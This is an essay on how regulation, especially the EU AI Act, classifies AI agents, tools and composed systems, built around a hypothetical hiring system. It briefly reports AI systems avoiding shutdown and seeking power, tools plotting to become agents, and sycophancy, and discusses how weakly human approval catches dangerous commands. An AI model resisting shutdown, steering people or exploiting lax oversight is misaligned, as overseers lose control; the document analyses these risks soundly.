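# Agents and tools in AI safety regulation, and the problem of composed systems

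## Agents, tools, infrastructure and composed systems

AI systems can be classed as agents or tools by who makes the last choice before something happens. An *agent* selects and carries out actions towards a goal, with no person choosing each one. A *tool* produces output that takes effect only when a person chooses to use it. *Infrastructure* is a service that carries, stores or computes for others without choosing what they do with it. Safety rules and liability law often treat agents differently from tools and infrastructure. This becomes difficult with a *composed system*, whose builder has joined separately made parts. An example is a single product that combines one company's model, another's database and a third's e-mail service.

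A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent in this sense. Once its owner presses a button, its sensors and program determine where it turns and which corner it cleans next. A spelling checker that underlines doubtful words is a tool, since it changes the text only when the writer accepts a correction. A telephone network is infrastructure, and carries an order for flowers the same way it carries a threat. The boundaries between these classes blur even in systems this simple. With autocorrect switched on, the spelling checker becomes an agent to a very small degree, because it uses the same dictionary to replace words without the writer's approval.

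The contrast between tools and agents is older than the current technology. In a 1984 interview, Apple co-founder Steve Jobs called the computers of the day tools, or "responders", and predicted that the next stage would be computers as agents, which would start to anticipate what their users wanted. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the interview in a collection of definitions of "agent" on his weblog. Researchers have since proposed formal definitions of agency, but a plain definition is enough to begin with.

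Developers use the word "tool" differently, to mean a function that a model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. When Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, studied agents in use in February 2026, it defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code and sending messages to other agents. For developers, then, having tools makes a system an agent, whereas the older usage contrasts tools with agents. Developers call a payment function a tool, for example, even though it moves money as soon as the software calls it, with no person in between. *Connected service* is a less confusing name for such an outside function, and it leaves "tool" free to mean a system that waits for a person.

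### The parts of an AI agent and its loop

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text that takes in text and produces more text. According to *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), a survey for the laboratory of the French data protection authority, the CNIL, developers usually add custom instructions, a form of memory, and connections to services that look things up or do things, such as sending e-mails and scheduling appointments. *Orchestration code*, which developers call a harness, is the ordinary software that feeds the model its inputs, runs the actions it selects and returns the results to it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes this loop, the connected services, the management of the model's input and the guardrails in the harness.

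The fullest public account of such a loop comes from OpenAI, which makes a programming agent called Codex. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, the page that introduces a piece of software. The loop runs like this:

1. The orchestration code prepares a long text for the model. It contains standing instructions, a list of the functions the model may ask for, a description of the user's computer and the request itself.
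2. The model reads the text and selects an action. Here it asks for a command that displays the README file.
3. The orchestration code runs the command.
4. The orchestration code adds the result, the contents of the file, to the earlier text and sends the whole back to the model, which selects its next action in the light of it.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another request. Bolin notes that one user message could set off hundreds of these calls.

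The model only produces text at each step of the loop. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), which compares official definitions with developers' own documentation, locates an agent's autonomy in the software around the model. Under its definition, a system is autonomous when the function calls requested in the model's text run without a human confirmation step. The paper also locates memory in the software. The model's trained parameters stay fixed while the agent works, and the software provides what product descriptions call memory by fetching stored text and putting it back into the input. Codex fits this description because it sends the conversation so far with each new request.

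In some products that connect a model to other services, the model does not choose the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer's code fixes the path in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", so a system described as "agentic" may not be an agent in this sense.

Codex is also a composed system. Some of its functions are built in, web search comes from OpenAI's model service, and others come from outside servers that the user has connected. Codex's restrictions on file and network access cover only its own command-running function. Bolin writes that the outside services have to enforce their own guardrails. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* concludes more generally that an agent's behaviour depends on four layers (the model, the harness, the connected services and the surrounding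 environment), although most policy discussion centres on the model. Anthropic sells models and has an obvious interest in shifting some of that attention to the other layers. But Osmond and Jego, two postgraduate researchers who don't sell models, go further and locate the real risk in permissions and orchestration code.

### A hiring system from six parts

Suppose an employer buys a hiring system to help with 200 applications for a warehouse manager's job. The software company that sold it, the builder, wrote the orchestration code and licensed everything else. Nothing in this hypothetical case is unusual.

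| Part | Who makes it | What it does | What its maker can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model developer | Reads text and produces text, including requests for actions | It returns text. It sends nothing and rejects nobody. |
| Résumé parser | Component supplier | Turns a résumé into fields such as jobs, dates and degrees | It copies out what applicants wrote and judges none of it. |
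| Ranking function | Component supplier | Scores the fields against the employer's criteria | It computes a score. It sets no cut-off. |
| Memory | Component supplier | Keeps earlier applications, messages and decisions | It stores records and returns them on request. |
| E-mail service | Component supplier | Delivers messages and calendar invitations | It delivers whatever its customers send. |
| Orchestration code | Builder | Feeds the model, runs the actions it selects and returns the results | It runs only actions that the model selects and the employer permits. |

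The employer makes none of the six. It supplies the job description, the criteria and the permissions, and it too can truthfully say that it bought a product that helps with recruitment.

In the first version of the hiring system, the model calls the parser and then the ranking function, searches the memory for earlier applications from the same people, and writes a ranked list with a few lines of reasons for each name. A recruiter reads the list and decides whom to invite. The system as a whole is a tool, even though the model selected several of the steps, because nothing happens to any applicant if the recruiter throws the list away.

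The second version has the same six parts. With the employer's permission, the builder has changed one setting so that the orchestration code also runs the model's requests to send e-mail. The model selects 150 applicants to reject and ten to interview, the e-mail service delivers the rejections and invitations, and the model books the interviews when the replies arrive. No recruiter has chosen any of these actions. The system as a whole is now an agent, though every statement in the table is still true.

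One setting can matter this much because autonomy is partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how autonomously a system operates without changing its capabilities or environment. As an intermediate option, the builder could let the system send invitations unaided but require a recruiter to approve every rejection. The builder could also stop the model from choosing the steps at all, and write a line of code that sends a rejection to anyone with a score below 60. *Building effective agents* would class that system as a workflow rather than an agent. The whole system would still be an agent under the broader definition that covers the vacuum cleaner, though the classification would not change the e-mail a rejected applicant receives.

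The suppliers may not know which version they are supplying. Anthropic reported in its February study that it can see little of how its customers build their agents and cannot reliably link separate requests to its models into one session. A model developer in that position might see a request to draft a rejection but not whether a recruiter would review the draft before it reached the applicant. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents widen these information gaps along the whole chain set up by the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In the hiring case, the chain runs from the model developer through the builder to the employer.

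### The dispute over "agentic"

The term "AI agent" has no legal definition, and people use it for different kinds of thing, according to the European Commission's AI Act help desk (*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*). The Commission adds that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model (one that can do many distinct tasks and go into many products) are enough to cover agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the omission as deliberate, on the grounds that the legislature chose a technology-neutral definition to avoid rewriting it as designs changed.

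According to the Commission's page, there is broad agreement that an agent, at minimum, takes in information from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment, such as issuing function calls. Read literally, this makes both versions of the hiring system agents, because even the model in the list-making version issues function calls to the parser and the ranking function. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal, which also covers both versions. Neither definition depends on whether a recruiter makes the final decision.

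Other bodies draw the line at the number of agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI" in its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025). It defines AI agents as single systems that perform tasks and call services to reach simple goals, and agentic AI as a system that coordinates several of them. Most products in use at the time were individual agents, so the EDPS wrote that they "cannot be considered Agentic AI". The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, which summarises a February 2026 OECD report, similarly says that the two terms are not interchangeable and that "agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents working over longer periods.

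Osmond and Jego call this a category mistake. They argue that the loop, together with the power to call outside services, makes a system agentic. A single model with write access to a live database has a great deal of that power, and may have far more than a dozen models that only pass messages to one another. They fear that a rule covering only systems with several agents would become a safe harbour for single-model agents.

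The EDPS's own example rather supports their case. It describes a medical system of four agents: one analyses images, one retrieves patient records, one combines the findings and suggests diagnoses and treatments, and one coordinates the rest. This system counts as agentic AI, although it mostly makes suggestions, apart from requesting further tests. The hiring system that rejects 150 people with one model does not count, but it would if the builder split that model's work among three coordinated agents, even though its power over applicants would not increase.

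Still, the criticism goes too far in places. *TechSonar* is a foresight publication, no legal duty depends on its vocabulary, and Osmond and Jego themselves describe its definition as non-binding. The EDPS also has a reason to single out groups of agents, because personal data that moves among them can create privacy risks beyond those of each agent alone. The other main document Osmond and Jego criticize is a landscape report that defines agentic AI as a multi-agent system. They attribute it to the Commission, but according to the European Commission's *Agentic AI* (2026), a notice on one of its own platforms, the StepUp StartUps Consortium published it. The Commission's help desk is more careful, and says only that people "sometimes" use "agentic AI" for configurations of several agents. And while Osmond and Jego object to official language that attributes human faculties to software, their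 own proposed definition describes an agentic system as "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

The data protection authorities also have not agreed among themselves on whether agentic AI must involve several agents. Darous, comparing their texts in August 2026, concludes that institutions generally seem to treat it as a system of several agents, but some definitions in the same survey fit that description poorly. The Spanish authority refers to "one or more agents". The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, applies the term "agentic AI" to a language model integrated with other software. France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs does not distinguish between "AI agent" and "agentic AI". Darous also notes that "conversational agent" remains a common name for the simplest chatbots, which only reply.

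Even an agreed definition of "agent" would leave open whether a rule should classify the parts of the hiring system, the whole system or its use. A rule could classify the parts, judging the model, the parser and the e-mail service each by what it does alone. The hiring system would then count as several harmless components, none of which rejects anybody. If the rule classified the whole system, someone would have to decide where the system ends and whether it includes the recruiter who could have intervened. If it classified the use, the same duties would apply to anything that sorts job applicants, whether it writes a list or sends the rejections itself.

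## Why a system that acts needs different safety rules from one that advises

A tool's error does harm only if a person relies on it, whereas an agent's error takes effect directly. Suppose the résumé parser in the hiring system misreads a two-column layout and records one year of experience for an applicant who has run warehouses for ten. If the system only ranks applicants, this one drops to 140th place, but a recruiter may still open the résumé, see the ten years and move the applicant back up. If the system also sends e-mail, the applicant gets a rejection within seconds, and a recruiter who notices the mistake afterwards can only write again to take it back.

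Repetition makes this worse. If forty applicants use the same résumé template, a recruiter reviewing them has forty chances to spot the fault, and may stop trusting the parser after the first few. The agent can send all forty rejections before anyone has looked at one. If the builder has sold the same system to hundreds of employers, the fault can cause rejections at all of them on the same day.

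An agent can also do damage when every part works correctly, because it chooses steps towards a goal and the goal may be slightly wrong. Suppose the employer asks the system to fill the interview slots as fast as possible. The memory shows who answered earlier messages within minutes, so the system invites those people ahead of better applicants who can't check their e-mail at work. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this goal misspecification in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, in which a system behaves as intended during training and testing but has learned a different goal that shows only in use. They worry most about subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining power. A tool could also rank applicants by how quickly they reply, but it would take no further steps to fill the slots.

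### Four traits that add up to agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four traits that each make a system more agentic, particularly in combination. Each trait is a matter of degree, and they draw no line between agents and other systems.

| Trait | What it measures | Hiring system that writes a list | Hiring system that sends e-mail |
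|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it | High: the model chooses which parts to call | Equally high |
| Directness of impact | How far its actions affect the world with no person in between | Low: a recruiter decides | High: the e-mail goes straight to the applicant |
| Goal-directedness | How far it acts as if pursuing a particular measurable objective | Moderate: it ranks by the employer's criteria | The same criteria |
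| Long-term planning | How far its decisions depend on one another over time, or on long-range predictions | Low: the work ends with the list | Higher: invitations, replies and bookings follow from one another |

When a system's impact is direct, there is no person in between who might catch a mistake. When its task is underspecified, the system takes actions that the builder did not choose and may never have thought of. A goal-directed system keeps pursuing a goal even if it is the wrong one, and when a system plans over the long term, one mistake can shape its later decisions. By changing one setting, the builder makes the system's impact much more direct and slightly increases its long-term planning.

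Chan and colleagues illustrate the scale with a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and decides which ones matter. A more agentic system takes only the topic and returns the finished review, so the user no longer makes those decisions. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. In their scheme, autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but follow a fixed routine inside the factory, so they count as autonomous but not as agents.

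On that view, the fixed rule that rejects anyone with a score below 60 has little agency, but it would still reject the warehouse manager whose résumé the parser misread. Directness of impact matters far more than the other traits for an ordinary error like that. The other traits matter for errors the builder could not have listed in advance, which are harder to write rules about.

*The AI Agent Index* (2025) used the four traits to select deployed agents for a survey, and found that only 19.4% had a disclosed formal safety policy and fewer than 10% had reported external safety evaluations. Some laws and proposals also grade systems by autonomy. But Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent does not shift responsibility away from people. They compare its developers and users to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

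### The proposal to build tools instead

If the danger comes from acting, developers could build systems that only advise. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which was working on AI with goals that would be safe for humanity. His example, in a passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another.

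Karnofsky described agents and tools as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a person. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose to have the program produce the summary instead of acting. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software already worked as a tool, and that a highly capable AI in "tool mode" would be extremely useful. He also thought it would be much safer, because it would have no goal that it could advance by misleading its user.

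Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, replied that summarising a plan is harder than it sounds. A program that explains a plan has to choose one explanation from many, and its rule for choosing will favour some effects on the listener. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky added that people often can't check the reasons behind good advice. For example, a chess computer's full justification for a move is a tree of billions of positions. He also disputed that most software waits for approval, since a car's stability control and a high-frequency trading program both act without it.

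The programming agents of 2026 support Karnofsky's view of design, because the software around the model can hold an action until a person approves it. But he also expected tool mode to be the normal way of using AI, and the evidence is now against that. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval of each action by default. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In this mode, an automated check replaces the person's approval.

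Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggested a way to avoid the choice. He modelled advanced AI as a growing pool of services, each with a bounded task such as translation or engineering design, and treated agents as one kind of product among many. General ability would come from combining these services, including some that develop new ones. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from January 2026, Drexler compares the arrangement to a large human organisation. Competing models draft plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, and specialised systems carry out tasks with set budgets. A system that has to finish a bounded task on time and within budget has little use for extra resources and little reason to resist shutdown.

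Drexler argues that AI has developed in this direction, since systems with many components now dominate. But dividing the work into narrow services doesn't by itself keep people in charge of the plans, as the hiring system that sends e-mail illustrates. Drexler saw some of this difficulty in 2019, when he wrote that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services joined together might start to behave like an agent. He expected especially difficult problems from people who deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making money. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found a cluster of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

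### Why customers and developers prefer agents

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicts that tools will lose to agents, however safe the tools are, partly because waiting for a person slows them down. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the pace. A recruiter who spends two minutes on each of 200 applications needs almost seven hours, and a better model won't shorten that, so an employer in a hurry will let the system decide without the recruiter.

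Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to compute, so it gets more out of the same resources. It can also decline to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has learned when not to act.

Later evidence supports the argument about speed. Anthropic reports, from a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Business customers who adopted auto mode also submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be because keener programmers adopted it first. Agent use was still concentrated in software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the function calls that agents made through Anthropic's public service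 in the February study. No other field accounted for more than a few percent.

The argument about intelligence is harder to settle. The language models inside current agents first learned by predicting fixed text. Gwern expected agents to outperform systems that learn passively in this way, but also notes that GPT-3, an early language model trained this way, could imitate agents convincingly. So a developer who trains a model only to predict may end up with one that can act as an agent when the surrounding software allows it.

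In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion by starting with a tool. He argued that if someone asks a capable tool for the best way to achieve almost any goal with the resources its owner controls, the most effective of those resources may be the tool itself, so the best plan is to turn it into an agent with that goal. A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does next, but not what the plan can contain.

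This dispute is now largely moot, because AI companies began building agents without needing a tool to recommend it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It adds that training models to be effective tends to make them behave more like agents anyway.

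Armstrong also described a less dramatic way for a tool to become an agent, one that is easier to observe. A plan might arrange for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which would indirectly make it an agent. Route planners come close to this without any such plan. Gwern notes that so many drivers follow Google Maps and Waze that the apps' directions change the traffic and can make an area much worse to drive in.

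### Scientist AI, a predictor that does not act

Karnofsky assumed that a program which only displays results has no motive to mislead. Language models have weakened that assumption, because developers train them partly on people's reactions to their answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of training favours answers that steer people over answers that inform them. It cites sycophancy, which includes telling users that their dangerous beliefs are right, as a present-day example of misalignment. A chatbot can be sycophantic even if it has no connected services.

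Their alternative is Scientist AI, which Bengio and several of the same colleagues had proposed in 2025. It would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It could predict that a swindler will lie without lying itself. Bengio and colleagues suggested using it to help scientists, check the actions that agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. They also expected the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to that solution.

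The 2026 paper describes two ways to keep such a predictor from becoming an agent. The first is to record claims in the training data as claims. If a website says that a drug works, the dataset records that the website said so on a certain date, which is true whether or not the drug works. The predictor then has to estimate separately whether the drug works, as one possible explanation of why people say it does. It learns about human goals and deceptions as facts about people, so it is less likely to imitate them. The second is consequence-invariant training, under which developers may not reward or select a version of the predictor because of what its predictions bring about.

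At the point of use, the predictor also serves as a guardrail. It estimates how much an answer or action would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with staying silent, and the surrounding software withholds anything above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, a bound on the chance that training produces a predictor that would be dangerous even behind this guardrail:

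chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training has favoured some over others. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many false safety judgements that fit together, and random error almost never produces these. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm.

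One objection is that a system trained for accuracy might learn to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that each training run uses a fixed dataset, so a predictor gains nothing from steering events. Later results may enter the data for another run, but only as ordinary observations. A planner that forms by accident inside the network is harder to rule out. They answer that it would have to show up in the predictor's written explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, but concede that the system might hold beliefs it cannot put into words. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design would run into the same alignment failures as agents.

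The guarantee also covers only a single predictor, not agents built on top of it or several predictors interacting. The step that rewrites the data has requirements but no finished algorithm so far. If the builder of the hiring system replaced its model with a perfect Scientist AI, asked how likely each applicant was to do the job well, and had the orchestration code reject everyone below 60%, the system as a whole would still be an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the predictor a more modest role, as a supervisor within a larger system. For example, an agent might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor would forecast the consequences, alongside independent verification and operational controls. That seems the most promising use for it, since many customers will keep buying agents.

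### How carefully people check what they approve

The case for tools relies on a person making the final choice, and recent evidence on how people make that choice is discouraging. The best numbers come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude Code shows users a command and asks for permission to run it, they approve 97% of the time. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

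To test whether people catch unsafe permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated check behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

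Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code, so programmers at work may do better. But they would have to do several times better for their approval to be a strong safeguard. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

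The February study found the same drift but interpreted it more hopefully. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions' experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections, the most common reason, and 17% were because users found Claude slow, stuck or doing too much.

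Stepping in works for code, because a programmer can usually restore the earlier version, but it works badly for the hiring system. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, and gave sending an e-mail to a customer as an example. The study also found that 73% of function calls appeared to involve a person in some way. A model made these estimates from limited context, and they can't show whether the person was paying attention.

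People do object more often when the decision is larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Users may reject a plan for reasons of taste, so this doesn't mean they catch 39% of dangerous plans. But the difference lends some support to Drexler's arrangement, in which people choose among plans and leave the small steps to machines.

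Replacing the person with an automated check may therefore make Claude Code safer, even though doing so also makes it more of an agent. The check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. But a rule that accepted any human approval as proof of safety would have favoured the worse safeguard.

### When the recruiter's approval stops counting

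Suppose the builder adds an approval screen to the hiring system that sends e-mail. The recruiter sees a name, a score and a recommendation to reject, and must click "approve" before the message goes out. The system is formally a tool again, but it works as one only if the recruiter catches the bad recommendations and refuses to approve them.

An employer could test whether a recruiter's approval is a real barrier by copying Anthropic's experiment and slipping in some fictitious applicants who meet every criterion but whom the system recommends rejecting. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a recruiter who approves 97 good recommendations out of 100 and stops three bad ones is doing the job properly. If the recruiter stops nine out of ten of the planted rejections, the human choice is a real barrier and the system is a tool. If the recruiter stops about one in seven, as Anthropic's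 testers did, most mistakes reach applicants as if no recruiter were there, and the system should have the same safety rules as an agent. Any exact cut-off between these cases would be arbitrary, but it should be stricter where a mistake loses someone a job than where it wastes a few minutes.

The recruiter's working conditions can show early on that the recruiter isn't really making the decisions. Someone who approves 200 recommendations in twenty minutes has six seconds for each, which isn't enough time to open a résumé. Someone who sees only the score has no independent reason to disagree with it, and someone whose manager complains about every override will soon stop making them. A single button that sends all 150 rejections is a clearer case, because the recruiter hasn't chosen the individual rejections.

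The version that only makes a list can also go from advising to acting, even without an approval screen. If the recruiter reads only the top twenty names, the system has in effect rejected the other 180 applicants, using scores that nobody examined.

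## How the EU AI Act classifies a composed system

The EU AI Act has no category for agents. It classifies AI systems mainly by the purpose their makers intend, so a hiring system's classification usually doesn't depend on whether, or how closely, a recruiter reads its list of candidates. Selecting people for jobs is one of the Act's high-risk purposes, so the version of the system that writes a list and the version that sends e-mail are both high-risk.

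Most of the resulting duties do not apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

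### The system and the model inside it

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The outputs must be able to influence physical or virtual environments. Both versions of the hiring system qualify, because recommendations and decisions both count as outputs.

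Some of the parts would not qualify as AI systems on their own. The e-mail service delivers messages and infers nothing from them. The classification of the ranking function depends on how its weights were set. If a programmer has fixed ten points for a forklift licence and five for a reference, it is probably ordinary software, but if it learned its weights from past hiring decisions, it is an AI system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, confirm that the Act does not cover every automated decision-making system.

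A few rules also apply to AI systems outside the high-risk class, and the European Commission singles out two as particularly relevant to agents. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities have applied since February 2025. The transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, require a system that interacts with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This is one of the few duties that could differ between the two versions of the hiring system, because only one version e-mails applicants.

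The language model comes under separate rules because it is a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and tell those who build on them about their abilities and limits. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that an agent built on another company's model therefore involves two regulated objects, the agent and the model, often with a different company responsible for each.

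The European Parliament and Council divided supervision in a similar way. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, generally supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group provides both, though there are some exceptions. The builder of the hiring system licensed its model from an unrelated company, so a national authority supervises the builder, while the AI Office supervises the model developer. If the model developer sold an identical hiring system itself, the AI Office would generally supervise both the model and the system.

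### Why a human decision does not change the class

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, where point 4(a) covers the recruitment or selection of people. The intended purpose is the use that the *provider* describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider, here the builder, is the party that places the system on the market under its own name. The employer is the *deployer*, the party that uses the system under its own authority.

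In its draft guidelines, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III, and adds that human involvement cannot change that purpose. In one of its examples, recruiters are free to review, override or supplement a ranking system's scores, but the system is still high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The list-making version of the hiring system matches this example almost exactly.

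The builder can't leave the high-risk class by adding an approval screen, because the Act requires human oversight of every system in that class. Under Article 14, the builder must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, override it and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, so an approval screen would be weak evidence of effective oversight.

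The builder's other duties are the same for both versions. It has to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, make the system log its operation, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, it must assess whether the system meets these requirements and register it in an EU database. A hiring system's builder does this assessment itself, because biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that can need an outside testing body. The Omnibus uses the term "agentic AI" only in a list of codes for what such bodies are competent to test, under "other emerging AI technologies".

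The employer has fewer duties. Under Article 26 it must follow the builder's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, keep the logs, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. The Act gives individuals no right to sue, as *Regulating AI Agents* points out, so a rejected applicant who wants compensation must rely on other law.

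### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

The Act's nearest equivalent to an exemption for tools is Article 6(3). A system with a purpose on the Annex III list can stay out of the high-risk class if the provider shows that it does no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of an activity that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
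- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work. The Commission also wants providers to read the four conditions narrowly, according to *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. For example, software that polishes a recruiter's finished assessment might qualify as an improvement, but *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that software that suggests a substantially different outcome does not.

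The exemption from high-risk classification depends on how much a system influences the selection of applicants, so it does not follow the distinction between agents and tools. In the European Commission's examples, a system that sends each applicant a personalised acknowledgement is exempt, even though it can do so without a person choosing each message. A system that ranks applicants is high-risk even if it only displays scores and leaves any action to a recruiter. A person's involvement supports an exemption only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory.

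The examples closely match several parts of the hiring system. Software that organises résumé information into a searchable database is exempt, and so is software that schedules interviews. The table applies the draft to all six parts.

| Part | On its own | Inside the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A general-purpose model, under the separate rules for models | The same rules for its developer, while the builder is responsible for the system around it |
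| Résumé parser | Exempt if it only organises what applicants wrote | No exemption, because its output feeds the ranking |
| Ranking function | High-risk, if it is an AI system at all | High-risk |
| Memory | Probably ordinary software | Part of the high-risk system when old records affect the ranking |
| E-mail service | Ordinary software | A supplied service, which the builder's contract must cover |
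| Orchestration code | Ordinary software | Part of the high-risk system |

Several suppliers could therefore truthfully claim that their part is exempt or outside the Act, but the builder can't combine these claims to conclude the same about the whole system. Under the European Commission's draft, several AI systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The stated reason is to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting up a system. The draft applies the same rule to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The parser loses its exemption because its errors, such as the misread two-column résumé, change the ranking.

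A part can keep its exemption if it is separable and doesn't contribute to outputs that materially influence an individual case. A scheduler that runs after a recruiter has chosen ten people to interview would probably keep its exemption. It would lose the exemption if the system favoured applicants who answer quickly, because the scheduler's record of reply times would then affect who gets an interview.

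This principle determines how the whole system is classified, but it doesn't make every supplier responsible for the whole system. The provider of the hiring system is the company that built it, not the company that sold the parser. If the employer had bought the parts separately and connected them itself, it would be both provider and deployer, because it would have developed the system and put it into service.

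The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the consultation on the draft was due to close on 23 June, and a final version was due before the high-risk duties begin. The Commission does not appear to have published the final version by early December 2026.

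### What suppliers owe the builder

The Act deals with most of the parts through contracts. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI system, model, service or component for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. For example, the parser's supplier might have to report how often its product misreads two-column layouts, and the model developer might have to give notice before it replaces the model with a newer version.

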